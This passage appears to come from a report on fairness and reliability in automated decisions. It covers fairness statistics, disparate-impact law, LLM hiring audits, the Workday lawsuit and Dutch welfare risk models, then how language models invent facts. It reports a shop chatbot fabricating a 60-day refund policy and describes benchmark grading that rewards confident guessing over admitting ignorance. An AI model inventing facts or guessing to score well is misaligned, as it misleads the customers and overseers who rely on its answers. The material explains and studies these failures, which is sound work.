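Large samples create the opposite problem, because a system can satisfy the guideline even when chance is not a credible explanation for the gap between groups. If a system advances 5,000 of 10,000 people in one group and 4,200 of 10,000 in another, the ratio of the two rates is 0.84, which satisfies the guideline, but the second group has 800 fewer successful applicants.

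Under the regulation, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. These exceptions matter because the ratio alone performs poorly. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* calculates that it would miss many real cases of discrimination and wrongly flag fair practices a substantial fraction of the time. Courts also look at sample size. The law firm Constangy's *Woefully thin statistics doom adverse impact claim* describes a judge who rejected a man's claim that a promotion process disadvantaged men, partly because so few people had gone through it.

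The ratio also leaves out anyone who never applied. If a job advertisement asks for "recent graduates", many older people will not apply, and those who do may be unusually well qualified. The system could then pass both age groups at the same rate even though the employer had discouraged most older candidates. The regulation also makes an exception where an employer's actions have discouraged applicants of a particular race, sex or ethnic group.

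### Why fairness measures conflict

Selection rates don't show whether the decisions were correct. Other fairness measures compare a system's errors across groups, and these measures can conflict with one another.

In a hypothetical example, a benefits office uses a system to choose which claims to investigate, from 1,000 claims in each of two groups. The base rate, here the share of claims that are overpaid, is 50 percent in group A and 30 percent in group B. The system works equally well for both groups by two measures. Its precision, the share of flagged claims that are overpaid, is 80 percent. Its miss rate, the share of overpaid claims it fails to flag, is 20 percent.

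| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Overpaid claims | 500 | 300 |
| Overpaid claims that the system flags | 400 | 240 |
| Correct claims | 500 | 700 |
| Correct claims that the system flags | 100 | 60 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 8.6% |

The false positive rate is the share of correct claims that the system flags. An innocent person in group A is more than twice as likely to be investigated as an innocent person in group B.

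No programming error caused this. Write *p* for the base rate, *v* for precision and *m* for the miss rate. The system flags a fraction *p*(1 − *m*) of all claims correctly. For every correct flag, a precision of *v* implies (1 − *v*)/*v* wrong ones. Dividing the wrong flags by the share of claims that are correct, 1 − *p*, gives:

false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity in 2017. If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and miss rate, their false positive rates must differ, unless the system produces no false positives or catches no overpayments.

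The office can equalise the false positive rates only by giving up something else. It could flag another 80 correct claims in group B, which would reduce precision there to 63 percent and help nobody. It could flag fewer claims in group A at the same precision, but bringing the false positive rate down to 8.6 percent would mean missing about two-thirds of that group's overpayments.

A more capable model would reduce the harm without ending the conflict. With a precision of 95 percent and a miss rate of 5 percent, the false positive rate would be 5 percent in group A and 2.1 percent in group B. Far fewer people would face a needless investigation, but group A's rate would still be 2.3 times group B's.

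Which measure should take priority depends on how errors affect people. In fraud screening, a false positive leads to an unjustified investigation. In hiring, a false positive gets an unqualified applicant an interview, so applicants have more to fear from a false negative, which denies an interview to someone qualified. Obermeyer and colleagues also note that a system can't satisfy every measure at once. They chose to compare the health of patients with equal scores because the hospital's programme was supposed to help the sickest.

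The base rates may also be skewed. If the office used to investigate group A more closely, it will have found more of that group's overpayments, and its records will exaggerate the difference between the groups. Obermeyer and colleagues make the same point about policing algorithms, which predict recorded crime and so partly reflect which groups the police have watched most.

### When a difference reflects the job

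Employers can reply that a gap reflects a real requirement of the job, such as the forklift licence mentioned earlier. Suppose 100 of the 200 applicants in the first group have a licence, but only 30 of the 100 in the second. If the system advances 60 percent of licence holders in each group and nobody else, it passes 60 people from the first group (30 percent) and 18 from the second (18 percent). The difference in licence holding then accounts for the entire gap.

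Statisticians can check this explanation by comparing applicants who have the same qualifications. But the calculation would come out the same if the 100 and the 30 were people who had graduated in the past ten years, so adjusting for a factor can show that it accounts for a gap but not that it justifies the gap.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a US Justice Department opinion, sets out the stages of a disparate-impact claim under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The complainant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative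 with less impact.

The approach comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. Duke Power had required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test, and both requirements disadvantaged Black applicants and employees. The Court ruled against the company because neither requirement was significantly related to job performance.

Under the federal guidelines that include the four-fifths figure, an employer can show this relationship, or validate its procedure, in three ways:

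- **Criterion validity:** scores predict important parts of how people behave at work.
- **Content validity:** the test reproduces part of the job, as a forklift driving test does.
- **Construct validity:** the test measures a trait that the job has been shown to need, such as spatial awareness.

The first suits a learned résumé score best. The logistics company could compare its drivers' scores with their later accident records. But it would have no accident records for the people it turned away, and if it used supervisors' ratings instead, any bias in those ratings would affect the result.

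How much evidence an employer should need is now in dispute. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that almost every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group, and that fear of lawsuits pushes employers to make decisions based on race. It would presume that common selection methods are related to the job and allow liability only where a practice has no plausible connection to the job. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* summarises a reply from former leaders of the equal employment agencies, who argue that the Supreme Court has long treated the disparate impact provisions as enforceable as written, and that the Office's opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined.

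This disagreement could decide a case about a learned score. Burrows holds that, under the law, any screening device must actually measure what the job requires, and showing that takes evidence. Under the Justice Department's reading, a plausible account of why the score might be useful could be enough, and a model's vendor can nearly always supply one.

The opinion is not a court ruling, and Congress has not changed the statute, but the EEOC intends to withdraw the guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the agency plans to issue the final rule in November 2026 and have it take effect in January 2027. It adds that private plaintiffs and state agencies could still bring disparate impact claims. Employers would lose the standard method for defending a screening tool but would still be liable for its effects.

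### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

An organisation can look for an alternative before anyone sues. It trains several models that differ in their targets, inputs or cut-offs, and tests each on records it kept out of training. It discards the models that don't do the job well enough, then compares how much the results of the rest differ between groups. The best result among many models will be partly due to luck, so the organisation needs to test the model it chooses again on new applicants.

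Obermeyer and colleagues did much of this with the hospital's data. They trained three models in the same way, all without race, and changed only the target. For each model, they looked at the 3 percent of patients with the highest scores:

| Target | Share of all costs in top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in top group | Black patients in top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
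| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Whether the third model is "equally effective" depends on the programme's purpose. It is about a quarter worse than the first at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, and it nearly doubles the share of selected patients who are Black. An organisation can therefore rule out almost any alternative by defining its goal narrowly enough.

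The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then worked with the researchers to change what the algorithm predicted to a combination of health and cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758.

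The law on such a search is less settled than the method. The Office of Legal Counsel maintains that even a race-neutral measure is intentional discrimination if it is meant to change the racial balance. By that reasoning, an employer might face a lawsuit for choosing a model because it narrowed a racial gap. But under Title VII, an employer can also face a lawsuit for refusing an equally effective model that would narrow the gap.

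## Evidence of discrimination in hiring and public benefits

An organisation can run these checks on its own system because it holds the records. Outsiders usually lack those records, so researchers test models with made-up applications, rejected applicants go to court, and regulators or parliaments open inquiries.

### Paired résumés

Economists developed the paired-résumé audit to test human recruiters. Researchers submit two applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually the name. If one group's applications consistently do better, the signal must be the reason. In one American experiment with more than 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered the chance of hearing back from an employer by 2.1 percentage points.

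In an early and widely reported audit of language models, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can measure how closely a résumé matches a job description. The models favoured names associated with White people in 85 percent of the statistical tests and women's names in only 11 percent. These percentages measure how often a preference appeared, regardless of its size.

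Later audits mostly test chat models, which can be asked for a decision directly. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) told 14 of these models to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to whether a candidate should get a phone interview. For each of 6,006 real American postings for entry-level jobs, they made four pairs of candidates, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name in each pair. Every model judged all 24,024 pairs.

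The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from May 2023, answered yes for White names 2.12 points more often than for Black names. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results were no longer significant after Gao and colleagues corrected for the number of models tested. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, ten newer models favoured women, and two showed no clear gap.

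| Model | Race gap in yes answers (points) | Sex gap in yes answers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12 in favour of White names | 1.92 in favour of men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | No clear gap | 5.80 in favour of women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 in favour of Black names | 2.12 in favour of women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 in favour of Black names | 0.18 in favour of women |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No clear gap | No clear gap |

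Gaps of this size would satisfy the four-fifths guideline. If a model passed 30 percent of White applicants and 27.88 percent of Black applicants, a gap of 2.12 points, the impact ratio would be 0.93, above the guideline's threshold of 0.8.

An average gap can also hide how much a name matters to individuals. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the largest gap in favour of Black names, gave different answers to the two candidates in 3,643 pairs, or 15 percent. It favoured the Black name in roughly 2,180 of them and the White name in 1,460. Most of these differences cancel out in the average, but each could mean that an applicant loses an interview because of a name.

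Gao and colleagues think the reversal may come from changes in how companies train models after the models have learned from raw text. That is plausible, but the audit did not test any training method and included only one model from before 2024. Every model received the same prompt, so the audit does show that the choice of model matters.

### Audits that disagree

Other recent audits found bias in different directions. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes Rozado's test of 22 models across 70 professions, in which nearly all the models preferred women. In *Who Gets the Callback?* (2025), researchers asked open-weight models to choose between an equally qualified man and woman, and most chose the man more often, especially for better-paid jobs. Jiafu An and colleagues (2025) had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés. It gave women higher scores and Black men lower ones,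 so a study of only race or only sex would have missed part of the pattern.

Results can also depend on what the model is asked to produce. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymised résumés from a public collection, one for a man and one for a woman in each of six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once as a regular recruiter and once as a senior human resources expert. The average estimate was higher for men in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent. For GPT-4o-mini in the recruiter's role, the difference was $899. Differences between racial groups were less consistent.

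This is consistent with the preference for women in Gao and colleagues' audit, because a model could recommend more women for interview and still suggest paying them less. An employer that checked only its interview rates would miss the pay gap.

The salary gap also depends partly on how the résumés describe the candidates. A man might be "decisive" and a woman "empathetic", words Keita and colleagues chose because people often describe men and women that way. To check the effect of these words, they gave both versions of 300 résumés identical descriptions. A man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models when they acted as a recruiter, but in only one when they acted as a senior expert. Masculine descriptions raised it in all eight cases.

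A phrase in the prompt about who is judging the résumé can change the measured bias. Haozhe An and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that scored 361,000 résumés, found that acceptance rates varied across 820 versions of a prompt. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) argues that the effects of an audit's design can be comparable in size to demographic bias.

Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested hiring prompts closer to those an employer would use. A simple instruction not to discriminate prevented bias in a basic test but failed when they added realistic details, such as a description of the company and a demand to be selective. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Because the employer writes those details, it can create a gap that the model's developer never saw in testing.

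### What a résumé audit leaves out

None of these audits tested a hiring product as an employer had configured it. Researchers wrote the prompts and often asked for only a yes or no, whereas a commercial tool may combine a model with its own scoring rules and a cut-off that each customer chooses. Keita and colleagues used résumés from a résumé-building site and describe these as realistic stand-ins for applications.

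The paired design also removes the differences through which many systems discriminate. The logistics company's filter, for example, gives low scores to people who left university long ago. Both résumés in a pair would have the same graduation year, so changing the name would not change the score, and the filter would look fair. Its effect on older people would appear only in a real pool of applicants, where graduation years differ.

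A hiring tool could pass a bias audit of its overall results while still systematically screening out some Black applicants, according to Stanford research mentioned in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). This is a problem for laws such as New York City's, which requires employers to have their automated hiring tools audited for bias.

Audits of models usually examine only the model's answer, not the hiring decision that follows. A recruiter may follow or overrule a biased recommendation, and the employer may interview ten people for one job. A two-point gap in recommendations could therefore become a larger or smaller gap in hiring, or disappear.

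### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known attempt to prove discrimination by a deployed hiring system is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to receive and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, filed it in February 2023, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. He said that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday, and that all of them had rejected him. According to HR Dive, some rejections came immediately or in the middle of the night, and he inferred that a machine had made them.

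Workday was not the employer for any of those jobs, and the court dismissed the first complaint in January 2024. As the law firm Proskauer explains, Mobley had not shown that Workday was an "employment agency" under federal law. Mobley then argued that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and in July 2024 the court allowed that claim to proceed. According to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024), the court held that a vendor can be liable in its own right when employers delegate a traditional function to it, such as rejecting candidates. The court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate impact claims, which don't require intent, go forward.

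In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally let people aged 40 and over pursue the age claim together as a collective. It covers those who applied through Workday's platform from 24 September 2020 and were denied what the lawsuit calls employment recommendations, but each person has to opt in. Lin's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes the standard at this stage as close to plausibility and says that the only consequence of certification is a notice to people who might want to join.

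Workday objected that it doesn't recommend or screen out anyone. Lin pointed to Workday's Candidate Skills Match feature, which compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She wrote that even if the software could not reject anyone by itself, the plaintiffs claimed it took part in the decision. Workday also warned that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that this was no reason to withhold notice, because the plaintiffs alleged widespread discrimination.

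The EEOC supported Mobley when Workday tried to end the suit, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered the agency and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. Private plaintiffs can still rely on disparate impact.

In June 2026, Lin ruled that claims under California's anti-discrimination law could proceed even for people who lived and applied for jobs outside the state. The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under state law an agent is liable for its own conduct, so Workday's liability doesn't depend on its customers' liability.

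Lin also kept a disability claim based on proxies. The plaintiff, who has asthma and survived cancer, alleges that hiring tools can detect medical leave or patterns of treatment and recovery. Lin removed two claims that went beyond the changes she had allowed. One concerned Asian American applicants, and the other treated Workday as an employer on the grounds that it used the same tools for its own hiring. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately over whether federal age law allows job applicants to bring disparate impact claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

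On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify a class action. They now allege harm to Black applicants, women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They also say that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, which could teach it past biases. Workday disputes this. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could have indicated his race.

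Workday filed its answer on 10 November. It opposed the class and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company makes these arguments:

- Employers choose which features to switch on, and their recruiters decide whom to reject.
- The three disputed features came from two different companies, which trained them on different data.
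- For most of the people who joined, there is no evidence that any of the features scored them.
- The plaintiffs' own expert did not analyse age and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.
- Applicants describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

The last comparison would be strong evidence if it covered pass rates for each age group, but as described, it covers only what the plaintiffs remember of their own applications. Most job applications fail at any employer, so we would expect rejections from both kinds of employer with or without discrimination.

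Mobley's own record has the same weakness. By the plaintiffs' count, employers using Workday Recruiting received more than 356 million applications in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, about one offer for every 13 applications. If each application had that chance independently, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would get no offers. Some people apply for much more competitive jobs than others, and among millions of applicants, thousands would get 100 rejections in a row by luck alone. Showing whether the software discriminates requires comparing outcomes between groups.

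The plaintiffs suing Workday have struggled to get the data they need. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep its bias tests confidential because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results for legal advice. The plaintiffs also could not make Workday hand over its customers' applicant records, because Workday had no legal right to demand them from the customers. Maatman, Brown and Underwood note in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. According to Workday, the data the plaintiffs did obtain does not include applicants' ages, which would explain why their expert did not analyse them.

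Workday calls the claims false and says its tools look only at qualifications. No court has found that the tools discriminated against anyone. Every ruling so far has concerned which claims may proceed, who may join or what evidence each side must hand over. Lin will hear both of Workday's November requests on 9 March 2027.

### Allegations against Eightfold and Meta

In a newer case, still at an early stage, job applicants sued Eightfold AI, which sells hiring software, in January 2026. They allege that it secretly compiled information about them and scored them for employers. They rely mainly on consumer reporting law, which gives people a right to see and correct reports that others use to judge them, so they could win without showing that any group received lower scores. A win might give applicants access to the scores needed to test for discrimination.

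The allegation about Meta's layoffs, which Atherton's list of incidents dates to 20 May 2026, concerns a difference between employees on protected leave, such as parental or medical leave, and other employees. A ranking based on recent output could create such a difference by placing people lower for months when they were not supposed to be working. Whether Meta's process did this is unproven. Testing the allegation would require the selection rates for employees on leave and for comparable colleagues at work.

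### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Evidence about public benefits can be stronger, because a regulator or a parliament can demand an agency's files. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. Officials often demanded the whole benefit back over a small mistake, such as a missing document or an unpaid part of the parents' own contribution. Many families had to repay tens of thousands of euros and fell deep into debt.

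From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to score benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in 2020 that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. It found this discriminatory and unlawful, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the reviewing officials received no information about why an application had scored so high.

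This finding of discrimination came from a regulator that had seen how the system worked. Nobody has yet obtained such a finding against Workday. But the model was only one cause of the scandal. In *Unprecedented Injustice*, published in December 2020, a parliamentary committee also blamed ministers, officials, lawmakers and judges for letting the harsh recovery rules stand for years. The government resigned the following month. Without the nationality indicator, the model would have flagged families more evenly, but those it flagged would still have faced the same ruinous demands.

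### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a system that would avoid repeating this history. Smart Check was meant to take over some of the work of caseworkers who decide which welfare applications need a closer look. A high score would send an application to an investigator, but the system could not refuse anyone a benefit. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published a joint account of the project in 2025, based on the city's documents and several versions of the model.

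The model used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets, earlier benefit claims and number of registered addresses. The city left out nationality, sex and age, along with likely proxies such as postcodes. It chose a type of model that let staff see how much each characteristic added to a score. It also consulted outside experts and a council that represents benefit recipients, and the council opposed the project.

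The team trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Even without those inputs, the first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants in tests. The team then reweighted the past cases, changing how much each one counted in training. In further tests on past cases, the gap between these groups nearly disappeared.

The city next ran the model on new applications for three months in 2023. It wanted to test whether Smart Check could find the applications that deserved investigation while flagging fewer people who had done nothing wrong, and whether the wrongful flags would be spread evenly across groups.

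In the pilot, Smart Check flagged more people than the caseworkers did and was no better at identifying applications that merited a closer look. It was also biased in a new direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. The journalists found in their own analysis that applicants with children were also more likely to be wrongly flagged.

The reason the bias changed direction is less clear. The reweighting was fitted to old investigations, and new applicants may have differed from the people officials had chosen to investigate. Chance may also have contributed, because a three-month pilot produces few wrongful flags in any one group.

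In November 2023 the city ended Smart Check. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, had promised less scrutiny of innocent people and no discrimination, but the pilot achieved neither. The city might have kept adjusting a biased model if it had been more accurate, but this one offered no gain in accuracy. The work returned to caseworkers, who can also treat groups unequally, so ending the pilot did not prove that the old method was fair.

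Amsterdam's experience supports part of the claim that governance matters more than capability. The model performed poorly despite careful preparation. But the city had decided in advance what the system had to achieve, tested it on real applications and was willing to stop, so the failure went no further than a pilot.

### What audits, lawsuits and inquiries can establish

If a rejected 52-year-old suspects that a logistics company's résumé filter discriminates by age, a researcher with access to the filter could test it with pairs of résumés that differ only in graduation year. Lower scores for the résumés with earlier years would prove that the filter responds to graduation year. The test would not show how many people lost a job, or whether the company had a good reason to use the filter.

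In a lawsuit, a court can order the company to produce its selection records and decide whether the job's requirements justify the gap. But the applicant first has to show enough for the case to get that far, and the useful records may be privileged, missing or held by someone else. The parties can also settle before the court makes any finding, as iTutorGroup and the EEOC did.

A regulator may be able to inspect the filter without waiting for an applicant to prove anything. It could read the inputs, as the Dutch authority did, and trace a score to the rejection letter. Such an inquiry can establish what one organisation did, often years after the harm. It would provide little evidence of how many other employers use a similar filter, because regulators tend to investigate where they already suspect a problem.

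## Why language models invent information

The online shop's chatbot promised a 60-day refund although the shop had no such policy. The explanation begins with how a language model writes.

### How a model produces a sentence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses all the text so far, including the customer's question, to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The system picks a token, usually one of the more likely ones, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

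Suppose the chatbot has written "We refund opened electronics within". A number almost certainly comes next. The model has learned from thousands of other shops' policies, and it might give "30" a probability of 45 percent, "14" 25 percent and "60" 8 percent. These probabilities reflect how such sentences usually continue and contain no information about this shop, but any of the numbers makes a fluent and specific sentence. Once "60" is in the text, the model makes the rest of the answer consistent with it.

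*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an explanation that applies to any model fitted to the statistics of a body of text, however it generates its output. According to the paper, producing text word by word is not the real cause, since people also speak one word at a time. As an illustration, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

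### Why true training text still leads to errors

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to give high probability to the kind of text it has seen. Kalai and colleagues show that this training produces errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. They show this by comparing the task of producing a valid statement with the task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

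Anyone can turn a text generator into a judge by accepting a statement if the model gives it a high enough probability. If that judge makes many mistakes, the generator must produce many errors. Write *V* for the set of valid statements and *E* for the set of plausible errors. The judge's test consists half of valid statements, which appear as often as they do in real text, and half of errors picked evenly from *E*. The judge accepts a statement if its probability exceeds 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors. The share of the model's output that is wrong then satisfies:

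error rate ≥ 2 × (judge's mistake rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements the judge accepts and how often those statements occur in real text.

The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. Each error that the judge accepts has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so if the judge accepts a tenth of all possible errors, the model produces those errors at least a tenth of the time. If the valid statements that the judge rejects make up a fifth of real text, a calibrated model also gives a fifth of its probability to statements below the threshold. Valid statements can account for only a little of that, at most 1/|*E*| each, so the rest goes to errors. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of statement makes up only half of the judge's test.

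The bound is conservative because it assumes that the training text contains no errors, and real training text contains many. It is informative only when wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones and δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by rescaling its probabilities. For questions and answers, |*V*|/|*E*| is the largest number of valid answers for any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers for any question.

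Suppose, for example, that users ask a model for the birthdays of 1,000 people, each equally often. The model has learned 800 of the birthdays but has never seen the other 200. Real text would give the correct date for all 1,000 people. Each question has 364 wrong answers and two acceptable ones, the right date and "I don't know".

For the 200 unfamiliar people, a calibrated model spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all, including the right ones. It misjudges 20 percent of the valid statements and none of the errors, so its mistake rate is 10 percent. The bound is 20 percent minus 2/364, or about 19.5 percent. The model's actual error rate is 19.9 percent, just under 20 percent because it occasionally guesses a birthday correctly.

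If the model answered "I don't know" about those 200 people, it would make no errors. But it would assign a fifth of its probability to a phrase that real text never uses there. This would raise δ to 0.2, and the bound would fall below zero.

Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program that answered questions using a fixed list of answers and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Their result applies to base models, which are models straight from pretraining. These models can't be both calibrated and free of errors about facts they had no way to learn.

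### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many facts are missing from the training text with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher has logged 100 sightings and 20 of them are of species she has seen only once, about one in five of her next sightings will probably be of a new species. Likewise, if 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The model may well have memorised the facts that appear once, but their number indicates how many others never appeared.

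The exact version adds corrections. Write *s* for the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, *N*. With at least 99 percent probability:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

With ten million birthday statements, *s* = 0.2 and a calibrated model, the corrections are about 0.5 and 4.2 percentage points, so the error rate is at least 15.3 percent. With only 10,000 statements, the second correction would be 90 points and the bound would be useless.

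This result needs a stronger assumption than the first, which is that the facts are arbitrary, so no other fact helps predict them. Birthdays nearly meet this condition, but refund periods are easier to predict because most shops choose one of a few standard lengths. The chatbot's guess about a refund period is therefore better than a random one, and also more believable when it is wrong.

Some errors have causes other than missing facts. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. The model receives the word in chunks such as "EEP" rather than as letters, which makes the letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons in writing before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. A better model can avoid errors like this, but it cannot work out a stranger's birthday. Models can also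 repeat falsehoods from their training text, though these are errors rather than fabrications.

### What grading rewards

After pretraining, companies train a model further to make it a useful assistant. This training could teach it to admit when it doesn't know something, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages such admissions.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Both have learned 60 of the answers. Model A answers "I don't know" to the other 40, while Model B guesses and gets 10 of them right.

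| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60 | 70 |
| Wrong | 0 | 30 |
| "I don't know" | 40 | 0 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs nothing | 60 | 70 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | 60 | −20 |

When a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing can only help a model's score. A developer who picks the version with the higher score will therefore pick the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit but might still rate "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented information.

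"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes including a confidence threshold, *t*, in each test question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model is right with probability *p*, its expected score for answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3) and 9 points at 0.9.

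Stating the threshold lets one model do well at every setting, by answering freely when the penalty for mistakes is low and abstaining when it is high. Kalai and colleagues want the scheme added to established benchmarks because they doubt that a few hallucination tests could outweigh all the others that reward guessing.

Benchmark designers have to choose the penalty for a wrong answer more or less arbitrarily, but a deployer knows roughly what a mistake costs. If a false refund promise costs a shop nine times what a correct answer saves it, the shop's chatbot should answer only when it is more than 90 percent likely to be right, and otherwise pass the customer to an employee.

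### How much the argument explains

*Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper that builds on Kalai's earlier work with Santosh Vempala, explains that in the original version of the theory, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces any statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. That version also covered only free-running text, with no questions. The 2025 paper counts errors instead, and adds questions and the option to abstain.

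A bigger limitation is that the bound applies to base models, while the shop rents a model that has been trained further. Further training can make a model less calibrated, as OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 showed, and a less calibrated model can fabricate at a rate below the bound. So the mathematics explains why models fabricate but does not predict how often a finished product will do so.

The argument about grading is less secure. Abstaining never earns the best score on a right-or-wrong test, but Kalai and colleagues did not train one model under each scoring rule and compare the results, so they have not shown how much of today's fabrication comes from the incentive to guess. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, which might prefer to blame the whole field's benchmarks rather than its own training.

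Penalties also work only if the model's confidence is accurate. Suppose a model is 90 percent sure of a set of answers but gets only half of them right. At a confidence threshold of 0.75, it will answer and lose an average of one point per question.

### How a model registers a familiar name

To abstain when it should, a model needs some internal indication of whether it has the answer. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier findings that a model's internal activity helps predict whether its answers are accurate. Two studies have looked at how this works for names.

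In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando and colleagues found patterns of activity in Google's Gemma 2 models that distinguished films, cities, songs and sports players the model had information about from those it did not. Artificially strengthening the "unknown" pattern made the model decline to answer questions about familiar entities, while strengthening the "known" pattern made it invent details about unfamiliar ones. The patterns were found in the base model and also affected refusals in the chat version, so later training seems to have used an existing signal rather than creating one.

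Anthropic researchers traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The model declined to answer by default. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activated features that suppressed the refusal, and the model answered that he played basketball. An invented name, Michael Batkin, did not activate them, so the model said it didn't know. When the researchers switched on the "known answer" features by hand, the model claimed that Batkin played chess.

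The signal can also misfire without interference. When asked for a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The researchers suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, even though the model could not recall any of his papers. This would help explain why fabrications often concern real people and organisations. A chatbot that has seen a shop's name many times may be more likely to invent the shop's refund policy than one that has never seen the name.

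These models were fairly small and are now more than a year old, and the Anthropic team said its method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The experiments that artificially strengthened patterns are still good evidence of causation, because changing one signal changed the answers.

### Why searching documents helps only partly

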